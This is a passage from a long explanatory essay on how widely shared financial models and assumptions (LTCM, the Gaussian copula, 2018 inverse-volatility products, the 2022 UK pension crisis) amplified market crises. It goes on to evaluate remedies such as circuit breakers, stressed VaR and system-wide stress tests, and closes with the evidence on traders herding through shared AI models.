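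Borrowing this much looked safe because the trades seemed unrelated. In five years of data, the correlations between LTCM's positions were typically 0.1 or lower. The fund assumed 0.3 to be cautious, but in the crisis they rose to about 0.7. If a portfolio has *n* equal positions, each with volatility σ and a correlation of ρ with every other, its volatility is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

LTCM had 13 major positions. With *n* = 13, the portfolio's volatility is 41% of σ at a correlation of 0.1, 59% at 0.3 and 85% at 0.7. The jump in correlations to 0.7 made such a portfolio about 43% riskier than it would have been at 0.3, the fund's cautious assumption. This explains only part of the fund's loss. LTCM's risk model predicted volatility of 14.5% a year, or about 4% a month, but the fund lost 44% of its capital in August 1998 alone, so its individual positions must also have moved much further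 than it expected.

MacKenzie attributes both problems largely to imitation. LTCM's profits had encouraged banks and other hedge funds to look for the same trades, until they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. In July 1998, the new owner of the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold its positions, which hurt everyone with similar ones. On August 17, Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Traders who lost money there sold other holdings, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. Managers and investors then lost patience, lenders wanted more collateral, and more traders had to sell. The premium on Royal Dutch shares at times exceeded 17%.

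LTCM had assumed that wider gaps would attract buyers, but many of the traders who understood these trades already held them and were trying to get out. Nothing about the oil business linked Royal Dutch shares to, say, British interest rates, but the same traders had bet on both.

There is some evidence that similar positions were common. The IMF's Garry Schinasi (*Finance & Development*, 1999) cites reports that LTCM had $80 billion of arbitrage positions in US securities, while commercial banks had an estimated $3,000 billion of similar exposures. "Similar" may be meant broadly here, so the second figure is a weak guide to how many positions overlapped. *A Review of Financial Market Events in Autumn 1998* (Committee on the Global Financial System, 1999) also lists "widespread emulation" of trading and risk strategies among the causes of the turmoil.

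The main rival explanation is a "flight to quality", in which frightened investors everywhere wanted safe assets that were easy to sell. This would have hurt LTCM even without imitators, because the fund had usually shorted the safer asset in each pair. MacKenzie therefore looked for cases where the two explanations would lead to different results. He compared six major stock indices, and LTCM had sold five-year options on all of them except Japan's. Between June and July and September, implied volatility rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points for those five indices and by 4.7 points for Japan's.

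He found a similar pattern in swap spreads, the gap between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap and the yield on a government bond. A flight to quality should widen these spreads everywhere. They widened by 0.23 points in the United States and 0.40 points in Britain, where LTCM had bet on a narrower gap, but by only 0.06 points in France, where it had bet on a wider one.

These comparisons support MacKenzie, but there are few of them, and the data came from the firm that LTCM's partners set up next. He acknowledges that the comparisons cannot separate the effects of imitation from those of a run on LTCM itself. In September, traders avoided anything they thought the fund owned. Bonds that paid out according to hurricane losses fell 20% on September 2, the day LTCM reported its August losses to investors, although hurricanes had not become more likely. Later that month, 14 banks put $3.6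 billion into the fund for 90% of it, because they feared a disorderly sale.

The second condition is the doubtful one, since LTCM's model might have failed without any imitators. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, argues that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, adds that LTCM's trades amounted to one general bet that spreads would narrow. Several of its futures positions made up more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, so it was hardly a price-taker even without imitators.

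MacKenzie's best reply is that investors also fled to safe assets after the attacks of September 11, 2001, yet the successor fund roughly broke even that month. People he interviewed thought other traders then had perhaps a tenth as much money in such trades as in 1998. But the successor fund was also smaller and borrowed less, so the comparison cannot show which difference saved it.

Knowing about the 1987 crash did not protect LTCM. Its staff included Gérard Gennotte, who had worked with Leland on a model of how hidden hedging can cause crashes, and its partners included a former associate director of the Brady task force. By early October 1998, *Long-Term Capital's short-term memory* (Jacobs, 1998) had already compared the fund's crisis to portfolio insurance.

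### The Gaussian copula before 2008

Before 2008, banks bundled loans or bonds into pools and sold slices of each pool to investors. The riskiest slice took the first losses, and the safest lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. To price a slice, a bank needed to know how likely borrowers were to default together. The Gaussian copula estimates the probability of each possible level of losses on the whole pool. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model through documents and 114 interviews.

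In its simplest form, the model gives every borrower a score

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

where *M* represents the economy and is the same for everyone, *Z* is the borrower's own luck, and both come from a standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if *X* falls below a threshold, which the bank sets to match that borrower's estimated chance of default. The correlation ρ determines how much of each borrower's fate depends on the economy.

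Take a very large pool in which each borrower has a 5% chance of default, and a slice that loses money only if more than 20% of them default. The model gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the slice loses money |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |

On average, 5% of borrowers default in every row. But a bank that used 0.1 when the true value was 0.3 would underestimate the risk of the slice by a factor of more than ten.

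Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* reports that investors, banks, rating agencies and regulators all adopted the model. But in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that four of the five modelers who gave them an opinion of it before the crisis were critical. If the model were right, one correlation should have fitted the prices of every slice of a pool, but traders had to use a higher correlation for the safest slices.

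Banks kept using the model partly because accountants and risk controllers used it too. A trader with a different model might not get credit for a trade's expected profit on the first day, or might not get permission to trade. "Once everyone was using it, you have to use it as well," one modeler explained, because its popularity had made it better at predicting the prices that other traders would quote.

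The model fits the pattern only if its spread also changed how borrowers default together, which it may have done to some extent. By making the safest slices look very safe, the model helped banks sell them and make more loans. Easier credit pushed up house prices and left many borrowers exposed to the same fall in prices. Banks also exploited rating agencies' software by building pools whose risks it missed, as MacKenzie and Bamford describe.

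But lenders had other reasons to relax their standards, including low interest rates and the ease of selling loans to someone else. More importantly, the first bank to use the copula for mortgages would probably have underestimated the risk too, because the available data came mostly from decades without a large nationwide fall in US house prices. The assumption was weak from the start, and the model's spread mainly increased the number of people who relied on it. Mortgage defaults don't require anyone to trade in a hurry, so the conditions about simultaneous trades do little to explain the original losses, though they may help explain why the prices of these securities fell so far once their owners tried to sell.

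A smaller episode in 2005, which traders called the "correlation crisis", fits the pattern better. Many hedge funds had taken on the riskiest slice of pools of company debt and hedged it with the next slice, in proportions calculated with the copula. When General Motors and Ford lost their investment-grade credit ratings that May, many funds tried to close this trade at once. The prices of the two slices then moved in ways the hedge didn't protect against.

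### Products that bet against volatility, 2018

The VIX is an index of expected volatility in US shares. Investors can't trade it directly, but they can trade futures on it. From 2009, ordinary investors could also buy products tied to those futures (Maizels 2018, *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, Bank of England staff blog). Some paid a multiple of the futures' daily gain. Others, called inverse products, gained when the futures fell. Markets were calm for most of 2013 to 2017, and an investor who held an inverse product for those five years would have ended with about eight times their money.

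Each product promised a fixed multiple of one day's price move, so its issuer had to adjust its position every day. Suppose an inverse product and a double product each have $100 million of investors' money, and VIX futures rise by 10%:

| | Inverse product | Double product |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | Short $100 million | Own $200 million |
| Position after the rise | Short $110 million | Own $220 million |
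| Investors' money after the rise | $90 million | $120 million |
| Position needed for the next day | Short $90 million | Own $240 million |
| Futures the issuer must buy | $20 million | $20 million |

The two products make opposite bets, but both issuers have to buy after a rise. An issuer must buy L × (L − 1) × the investors' money × the percentage rise, where L is the multiple it promises. The amount is the same for a multiple of 2 as for −1.

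On Monday, February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and VIX futures rose. According to BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), other traders knew that the issuers would have to buy just before 4:15 p.m., and appear to have begun bidding up prices at about 3:30. The higher prices forced the issuers to buy even more. In one minute at 4:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the entire market.

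One-month VIX futures rose 96% that day, their largest rise ever. XIV, a popular inverse product, fell 84%, and its issuer shut it down. An exact inverse of the futures would have lost 96%, so the 84% figure probably reflects the fall in XIV's trading price rather than in the value of the position behind it.

All four conditions seem to have held. Issuers relied on being able to buy futures near the price they used in their calculations. A single small product could do this, but the issuers all had to buy within minutes of each other. Maizels reports an estimate from market contacts that they needed 120,000 to 250,000 contracts, or 55 to 110% of an average day's trading in the two nearest contracts. The products had about $4 billion of assets at the end of 2017, which was very large for the VIX futures market, though tiny compared with the US stock market.

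Any doubling of the futures would ruin an inverse product, even one with a single user, but a doubling was much less likely without the issuers' purchases. BIS found that the VIX rose far more than the fall in share prices would normally imply, and Maizels notes that expected volatility in currencies and interest rates rose much less.

It is less clear whether the buying also lowered share prices. Maizels's contacts thought such products generally had little effect on the S&P 500. BIS saw signs of an effect, since turning points in VIX futures came before those in stock-index futures. Dealers who sold VIX futures to the issuers had hedged by selling stock-index futures, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987. Central Bank News (2018) made the same comparison in its report on the BIS review.

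### British pension funds, 2022

When long-term interest rates fall, a pension fund needs more money today to cover the payments it has promised decades from now. Many British funds protected themselves with long-dated gilts (UK government bonds), whose prices rise when interest rates fall. To buy enough gilts while also keeping money in shares, funds borrowed against the gilts they had or used derivatives with much the same effect. This strategy is known as liability-driven investment (LDI).

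Suppose a fund owns £100 million of gilts, bought with £67 million of borrowed money, and a rise in yields of one percentage point cuts their price by about 20%. The gilts are now worth about £80 million, and the fund's own stake has dropped from £33 million to about £13 million. Its leverage has doubled from about 3 to 6. Lenders demand more collateral, and unless the fund can find cash elsewhere, it has to sell about £40 million of gilts to return to a leverage of 3.

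The pension fund may be better off, because its future payments now cost less in today's money. But it cannot use that improvement to meet a collateral call. Funds therefore relied on yields rising slowly enough for them to raise cash, and they typically kept enough collateral for a rise of 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts that it planned to fund by borrowing. By September 28, the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by about 1.3 points. Funds that managed money for many small pension schemes had particular trouble because they could not get the cash they needed from each scheme's trustees within days. They sold gilts instead, which lowered prices and led to more collateral calls. The usual buyers of long-dated gilts were other pension funds, many of which were also selling.

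The Bank of England told Parliament that, without its help, funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, compared with average trading of about £12 billion a day. On September 28, it promised to buy long-dated gilts for a limited period, and 30-year yields fell by about a percentage point that day. By October 14, it had bought £19.3 billion. The quick recovery in prices suggests that forced sales had pushed them down, though the promise of a large buyer would also have reassured investors with no connection to pension funds.

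Researchers at the Bank later estimated that the funds' forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. In the earlier linear sum, the share of a fall caused by users' selling equals the feedback factor *g*, so the estimate implies that *g* was at least 0.5. It also implies that without the selling, yields would have risen by only around 0.65 points, less than most funds had prepared for. If the estimate is right, the funds' own sales pushed the rise beyond what their safety margins could cover.

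This case therefore fits the pattern well. Gilts are usually among the easiest assets to sell, so a single fund could have sold its holdings without trouble, but many funds had to sell the same bonds within days. The main uncertainty is how much of the trouble to blame on thin margins. Yields had been rising for most of the year and had already used up some funds' collateral, so a few might have been forced to sell even if no other fund had used the strategy.

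### The eight cases compared

| Case | What users assumed | Evidence of wide use | What broke the assumption | Strength of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | They could sell at every price on the way down | $60–90 billion of insured assets; over 40% of futures sales on October 19, excluding locals | Insurers' sales and other traders' fear of them | Strong for futures; disputed for the crash as a whole |
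| Value-at-Risk limits | Their own responses would not change volatility | Banks worldwide; capital rules | Possibly forced sales, as in Japan in 2003 | Plausible; evidence mostly indirect |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Their many bets would not fail together | Inferred from similar losses and trading patterns | Rapid closing of similar portfolios | Fairly strong, though indirect |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Volume showed how much the market could absorb; other traders would stay | One known user of the selling program; many firms with automatic stops | Buyers withdrew together | Partial |
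| LTCM, 1998 | Its positions were nearly unrelated | Traders' accounts; rough estimates of similar exposures | Imitators' sales, a flight to quality and a run on the fund | Moderate |
| Gaussian copula, before 2008 | Defaults were only loosely linked | Investors, banks, rating agencies and regulators | Mostly a misjudgment from the start | Weak |
| Bets against volatility, 2018 | They could buy futures near the quoted price | Required purchases of 55–110% of a day's trading | The issuers' own purchases | Strong |
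| British pension funds, 2022 | Yields would rise slowly enough for them to raise cash | Possible sales of at least £50 billion | Forced gilt sales after a shock from government policy | Strong |

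## Measures meant to keep assumptions true as use spreads

After most of these crises, regulators and exchanges tried to prevent a repeat. Some measures give buyers more time to arrive when many users of a model want to sell. Others reduce how much those users have to sell after prices fall, or make it less likely that they all sell at once. Several have helped, but they can also give investors something new to rely on together.

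### Revealing hidden demand

In October 1987, buyers could not tell portfolio insurers' sales from sales by people with bad news. With "sunshine trading", a fund announces a large sale in advance. Buyers can then prepare offers and have less reason to see the sale as a sign of trouble. Gennotte and Leland's model implies that prices would then fall much less.

In 1987, portfolio insurers did not announce their trades in advance, partly because US futures rules banned prearranged trades and an announcement might have counted as one. Miller and colleagues write that apparently nobody was willing to test the rule, so some very large orders went straight to the trading floor. They asked the futures regulator to review the question urgently.

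In the theoretical model in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991), announcing a trade usually lowers costs for the trader who announces it, but it could help or hurt other traders. For example, if some sellers announce their trades, buyers may become more suspicious of sellers who don't.

An announcement also lets other traders trade ahead of it, as they seem to have done in February 2018 when the issuers of volatility products had to buy futures. Announcing a trade therefore works best when many traders have the money and time to compete to take the other side. A portfolio insurer would have trouble announcing an exact amount, because its sales depend on how far prices fall. It could publish its selling rule instead, but this would make its trades even easier to exploit.

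Traded options would also reveal hidden demand, and Miller and colleagues wanted regulators to review the position limits that had discouraged portfolio insurers from using them. They also criticized rules that kept buyers out of the futures market. Mutual funds with a steady inflow of new money were natural buyers when futures were cheap, but most funds avoided futures because a fund could lose its tax exemption if more than 30% of its gross income came from investments held for less than three months. Removing such obstacles can add market depth without requiring any announcements.

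Investors can also report their trades to regulators without telling the public. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended a system for monitoring stocks, futures and options together. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC adopted rules for a consolidated audit trail, a detailed record of orders and trades. Such records make it much easier to explain a crash. To prevent one, regulators would also need to know how much each investor would sell after a given fall in prices, which records of past trades do not show.

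### Trading halts

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading after a large fall, which gives buyers time to raise money and study prices. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the trouble US exchanges have had deciding how large the fall should be. The first thresholds, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, or about 12% and 19% at the time. The exchanges raised the thresholds in 1997, but share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading on October 27 that year. Prices kept falling after the market reopened, and a second halt closed it for the day.

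The exchanges then set the thresholds for halting trading at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to stop the flash crash. The futures exchange's five-second pause that day was a separate safeguard. Under the rules adopted in 2012, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual stocks also have price bands, and trading in a stock pauses if its price stays at the edge of its band.

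The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020:

| Date | Time of halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had helped calm the market. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. But the group consisted of exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, and it could not observe how the market would have behaved on those days without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading resumed,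 but that the halts increased purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

Halts can also speed up selling before they begin. If the market is down 6%, a trader who has to sell that day may sell at once to avoid getting stuck, and enough such sales would push the market to the 7% drop that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, making a halt more likely. They report that market data support its predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices, according to MIT Sloan.

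Other researchers have found the opposite. Clapham (2018) found in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* that trading slowed as prices neared the threshold for an automatic interruption. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reports that traders also tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The working group noted that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and that its fall on March 16 stopped short of 13%.

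These findings may be compatible if traders care mainly about how long they will be unable to sell. Most sellers lose little by waiting 15 minutes but can lose a lot by waiting until the next day. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day, because prices have never come close to it under the current rules. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of at a set price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

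A halt also leaves some of the pressure to sell in place. A trader with a margin call still needs cash, and a portfolio insurer still has too much stock. Portfolio insurance also assumes continuous trading, which a halt interrupts. If an insurer cannot trade during a fall, the portfolio can end up below the promised floor, whether the cause is a shortage of buyers or a circuit breaker.

### China's four-day trial

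China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The market closed early on January 4 and again on January 7, when the index reached the 7% threshold after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

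The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* cites data showing that the index moved more than 5% on 13 days in 2015. The thresholds were also close together, so after the first halt a further fall of two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. This gave investors a good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

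*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their own upper price limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times stronger when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. This suggests that two safeguards can strengthen each other's side effects. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts increased volatility and delayed price adjustment. But the evidence comes from two days in a market that was already falling, so it supports the conclusion that this design was poor much more strongly than the conclusion that halts are harmful in general.

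### Limits that react less to current volatility

A VaR limit forces sales when volatility rises because VaR is calculated from recent prices. Regulators can weaken this link by including prices from an older crisis. In 2009, the Basel Committee added a capital charge for stressed VaR, which a bank calculates by applying the price changes of a bad 12-month period to its current portfolio. Stressed VaR therefore does not jump when today's market becomes volatile.

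Take the earlier bank with capital of 10, and suppose that volatility in the stress period was 3% a day. The table shows how much it can hold if different measures of its ten-day risk must stay at or below 10:

| Risk measure | Limit at 1% volatility | Limit at 2% volatility | Bank must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current VaR | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Current VaR plus stressed VaR | 34 | 27 | 20% |
| Stressed VaR alone | 45 | 45 | Nothing |

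The bank in the last row still has to sell after a loss, because the loss reduces its capital. But its leverage is only 4.5, so it sells about 3.5% of its position for each 1% fall in price, compared with about 13% for the bank in the first row. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, the feedback factor reaches 1 when banks like the one in the last row own about 6% of the market, compared with 1.6% for banks like the one in the first row.

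The drawback is that the bank can hold only a third as much in calm markets, so other investors have to bear the risk it no longer takes. In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model, well-capitalized banks reduced volatility by taking on such risk, so stricter limits could make ordinary days more volatile. Using old data also creates a new way for banks to crowd into the same assets, since an asset that did well in the chosen crisis looks safe to every bank that uses the same period.

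Under the later switch to expected shortfall, a bank can no longer ignore a huge loss just beyond the cutoff, because the measure averages the losses in the worst 2.5% of cases. The new rules also set liquidity horizons, the time a bank is assumed to need to sell or hedge a risk. These range from 10 days for large companies' shares to 120 days for some complex credit products. For risks with a 40-day horizon, such as those of highly rated corporate bonds, the basic 10-day figure roughly doubles.

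Liquidity horizons only partly correct the assumption that every asset is easy to sell. Regulators set them by type of asset, so they stay the same however many banks need to sell.

### Margin floors and their cost

Clearinghouses face a similar choice when they set initial margin. European rules have given them three ways to make it steadier: collecting an extra 25% in calm markets that they can use up under stress, giving at least a 25% weight to data from stressed periods, or never charging less than ten years of data would imply. Under the first option, a trader whose calculated margin is $100 pays $125. If stress then raises the calculated margin to $200, the trader owes only $75 more, instead of $100.

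Initial margin can rise much less in a crisis if clearinghouses' models already include data from earlier ones. In a Bank of England (2024) exercise with clearinghouses and other firms, a hypothetical market shock raised initial margin by less than 5% over ten days. In the turmoil of early 2020, it rose by 40% globally. The Bank attributes the small increase to models that already included data from the 2020 and 2022 crises. Once those data are too old to be included, margins may fall in calm markets and then jump in the next crisis.

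Traders also need to know how much cash a clearinghouse might demand. In the same exercise, clearing members, the firms that deal directly with clearinghouses, typically estimated nine times as much as the clearinghouse itself did. They had assumed that margin would rise as it had in past crises. Overestimating was the safer error, but the same method could produce estimates that are far too low in another crisis. In January 2025, international regulators published proposals for clearinghouses to disclose how they calculate margin and to offer better tools for simulating it, according to PostTrade 360's *BoE stress test*.

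Miller and colleagues compared the cost of high margins to a tax. They considered a pension fund that wants to hedge a quarter of a $1 billion share portfolio. With the 50% margins that some people were demanding after the 1987 crash, it would have to deposit $125 million with a broker. The fund would probably sell shares directly or hedge abroad instead. If many funds left, the futures market would have less depth, so a very high margin could make it less stable. This objection is weaker for modest floors, which mostly require traders to deposit money in advance that they would otherwise have to find in a crisis.

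### Larger buffers for British pension funds

After the 2022 gilt crisis, British authorities recommended that LDI funds keep enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, well above what most had prepared for. If gilts lose about 20% of their value for each point, as in the earlier example, a fund with £100 million of gilts needs about £43 million of its own money to survive a 2.5-point rise, compared with £20 million for a one-point rise. The fund cannot invest the extra £23 million in shares, which is a substantial cost for protection it will not need in most years.

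The Bank of England's exercise suggests that the larger buffers work but move some of the selling elsewhere. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points in the scenario, and the funds met their margin calls mostly by handing over gilts instead of selling them. The funds then needed £16.5 billion from the pension schemes that invest in them, because they wanted to refill their buffers right away. The schemes raised much of that money by selling other assets, often under instructions agreed in advance and regardless of price.

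Many of these sales were of sterling corporate bonds. Investors and banks together wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of highly rated bonds, but the banks that make markets in them were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books. Trading had averaged about £1 billion a day in 2023. The Bank concluded that this market could suddenly become illiquid, though it found no evidence that falling bond prices would set off another large round of sales.

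A buffer protects a market best if its owner can refill it slowly. A fund that uses half its collateral and takes three months to replace it gives other investors time to enter the market. If the fund has to replace the collateral within a week, the buffer may delay its sales by only a few days. However, a second shock might come while a slowly refilled buffer is still low.

### Testing many firms at once

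An ordinary stress test checks whether one firm could survive a given fall in prices. It treats that fall as fixed, even if the firm and its competitors would sell enough to make it worse. In its "system-wide exploratory scenario", the Bank of England instead asked around 50 firms how they would respond to the same shock. The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearinghouses, and accounted for more than 60% of trading in the gilt market.

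In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tensions shook markets for ten business days, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The exercise had two rounds:

1. Each firm estimated its losses and margin calls and explained what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank added up the answers and scaled them to represent the whole market.
2. The Bank worsened the scenario to reflect those answers. Corporate bonds lost more value and borrowing became harder. Firms then said whether they would change their plans.

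This is close to calculating the first steps toward the fixed point in the feedback sum, except that firms, rather than a formula, supplied the responses. Non-bank firms faced £94 billion of margin calls and sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, around 70% of what banks were willing to take on without charging more for the risk.

The exercise also showed that participants' plans could not all succeed. More than half of the participating fund managers thought they could borrow more through repo (secured short-term loans). But over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have granted extra repo. The banks had money to lend but worried about which customers might default. Each bank's caution was reasonable, but together the banks would have removed a source of cash that many funds were counting on.

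The results depend heavily on the date and the scenario. The Bank used firms' positions from October 31, 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later, they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that a similar shock at that point, combined with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could add as much as £5 billion to gilt sales, more than doubling the original total.

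It is therefore risky to treat one exercise as proof that a type of firm is safe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Bank of England’s System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise (SWES) Tells Us* (2025) emphasizes that mutual funds and money market funds neither started nor drove the stress, and compares this with similar findings by ICI, the fund industry's association. The post acknowledges that the findings depend on the scenario. The Bank notes that money market funds held more liquid assets than the rules required, so they could become less resilient without breaking any rule.

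Firms may also act differently in a real crisis than they say they would, particularly if regulators are reading their answers. Still, it is useful to learn that a bank and its customer gave contradictory answers, because at least one of them must be wrong. In December 2025, the Bank launched a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, where investors lend to or own companies without trading on an exchange.

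### Keeping models different

If users of different models react differently, their trades can partly cancel out. Suppose investors with 10% of the market all sell 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall in price. With *m* at 5, the feedback factor is 1 and the fall has no limit. If half of them instead added 1% to their holdings for each 1% fall, the feedback factor would be 0.25, and a first fall of 3% would grow to only 4%.

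Banks are also less likely to all reach their limits on the same day if some update their volatility estimates quickly and others slowly.

Using different software helps little if every model leads to the same trade. The standard VaR models that Federal Reserve researchers tested all failed together in early 2020, so a mix of them would not have spared banks from pressure to sell at the same time. It matters more that some investors, such as those with little debt and no need for cash soon, can buy when others must sell.

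Regulation tends to push firms toward similar models. A supervisor has to judge whether each bank's model is good enough, and it is hard to justify approving one that looks worse than the standard method only because it is different. The Basel Committee's newer rules also stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets from dropping below 72.5% of what standard formulas give. This makes it harder for banks to benefit from choosing a model that understates their risk, but it also gives them less reason to maintain their own models.

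Software vendors and competition also push firms toward the same models, as they did with quantitative funds before 2007 and with the Gaussian copula. A manager who loses money with an unusual model may lose clients, and losses are easier to excuse when everyone else has them too. A variety of models benefits the whole market, but each firm bears the risk of using a different one, so firms will probably provide too little variety on their own.

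The Bank of England's exercise found that many firms still measured risk in similar ways and relied on recent data. As the crises of recent years drop out of that data, the firms' risk limits may loosen at about the same time, then tighten together in the next crisis.

### When everyone relies on the same remedy

A remedy can itself rely on an assumption that many firms share. LDI funds now count on pension schemes to send them cash, and the schemes count on selling corporate bonds or withdrawing from other funds. Many fund managers expected to use repo, which would have worked if only a few had asked for it. These plans have the same weakness as portfolio insurance, although with larger buffers, prices have to move further before anyone needs to use them.

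Trading halts are less vulnerable to wide use because they don't require anyone to buy or sell, but traders who expect a long halt may rush to close their positions before it starts. Stressed VaR works even if every bank adopts it, as long as the banks don't all crowd into assets that held up in the last crisis. In general, remedies that reduce investors' need to trade during a crisis are safer to adopt widely than those that help each investor trade faster or borrow more.

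A central bank can support a market that private buyers have left. The Bank of England is adding a facility that would lend directly to eligible pension funds, insurers and LDI funds during severe trouble in the gilt market. Unlike a private bank, it can create the pounds it lends, so it can lend even if many funds need cash on the same day. But funds that expect this help may keep smaller buffers, and ineligible funds will still have to find another lender or sell.

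## Evidence on many traders using the same AI models

Investors who ask the same AI model for advice could all get the same answer and sell the same shares at about the same time. As of October 2026, no published investigation appears to have traced a market crash to shared AI models. The argument that they could cause one is based mostly on simulations and official warnings, and the best available data on real funds are evidence against it.

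Some researchers cite the 2010 flash crash as an early example of the danger. It is weak evidence about today's AI, because it happened long before investors had language models.

### Official warnings and actual use

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, had warned in a 2024 report that widespread use of AI could lead firms to model markets in similar ways, which would make markets move together more, according to *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025). The board also asked authorities to consider how to fill gaps in their data on the use of AI in finance.

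In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by its scientific advisers (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues). *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the report for the concern that institutions using similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on faulty outputs. Both boards describe what could happen and do not claim that it has happened.

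Professional investors seem to give AI only limited control so far. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a study by the EU securities regulator ESMA, found that funds promoting their use of AI were a small part of the industry. Fund managers mainly used language models to support people's decisions.

Ordinary investors may rely more heavily on the same few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, though only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. It also cites data showing that one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot usage in September 2026. These figures do not measure how much money people invest on a chatbot's advice.

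### What data on real funds show

NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes a study of 7,896 US hedge funds by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu. They counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned AI techniques for predicting prices or generating trading signals. The returns of AI-driven funds were less alike than those of other funds. The average correlation between two funds' returns was 0.021 among AI-driven funds and 0.124 among the others.

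This is good evidence that using AI does not automatically lead funds to make the same trades. But the AI-driven funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024. Even if they had put all of it into US shares, they would have owned far less than 0.1% of the market, so their returns are weak evidence of what would happen if AI use were widespread. Traders whose returns have a low average correlation can also still all lose money on the same few days, as banks discovered in March 2020. And funds that each build their own model may differ more than investors who all ask the same chatbot.

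AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds before 2017, but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Crowding could explain the decline, but so could better methods at competing funds. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using newer, generative AI earned 2–4% more a year, adjusted for risk, than funds not using it, and that hedge funds' use of it made prices more efficient.

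Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, simulated institutions' portfolios and found that they became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. They calibrated the simulation to patterns in the reports that large US investors file on their holdings, and measured similarity on a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (the same assets in the same proportions). Their result seems to be the opposite of the hedge fund study's, but a simulation like this can show only that AI could make portfolios more alike, not that it did. Real portfolios could also have become more similar for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds.

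Meng and Chen's theory has the same limitation. It concerns how quickly a profitable trading signal fades as more investors use it:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

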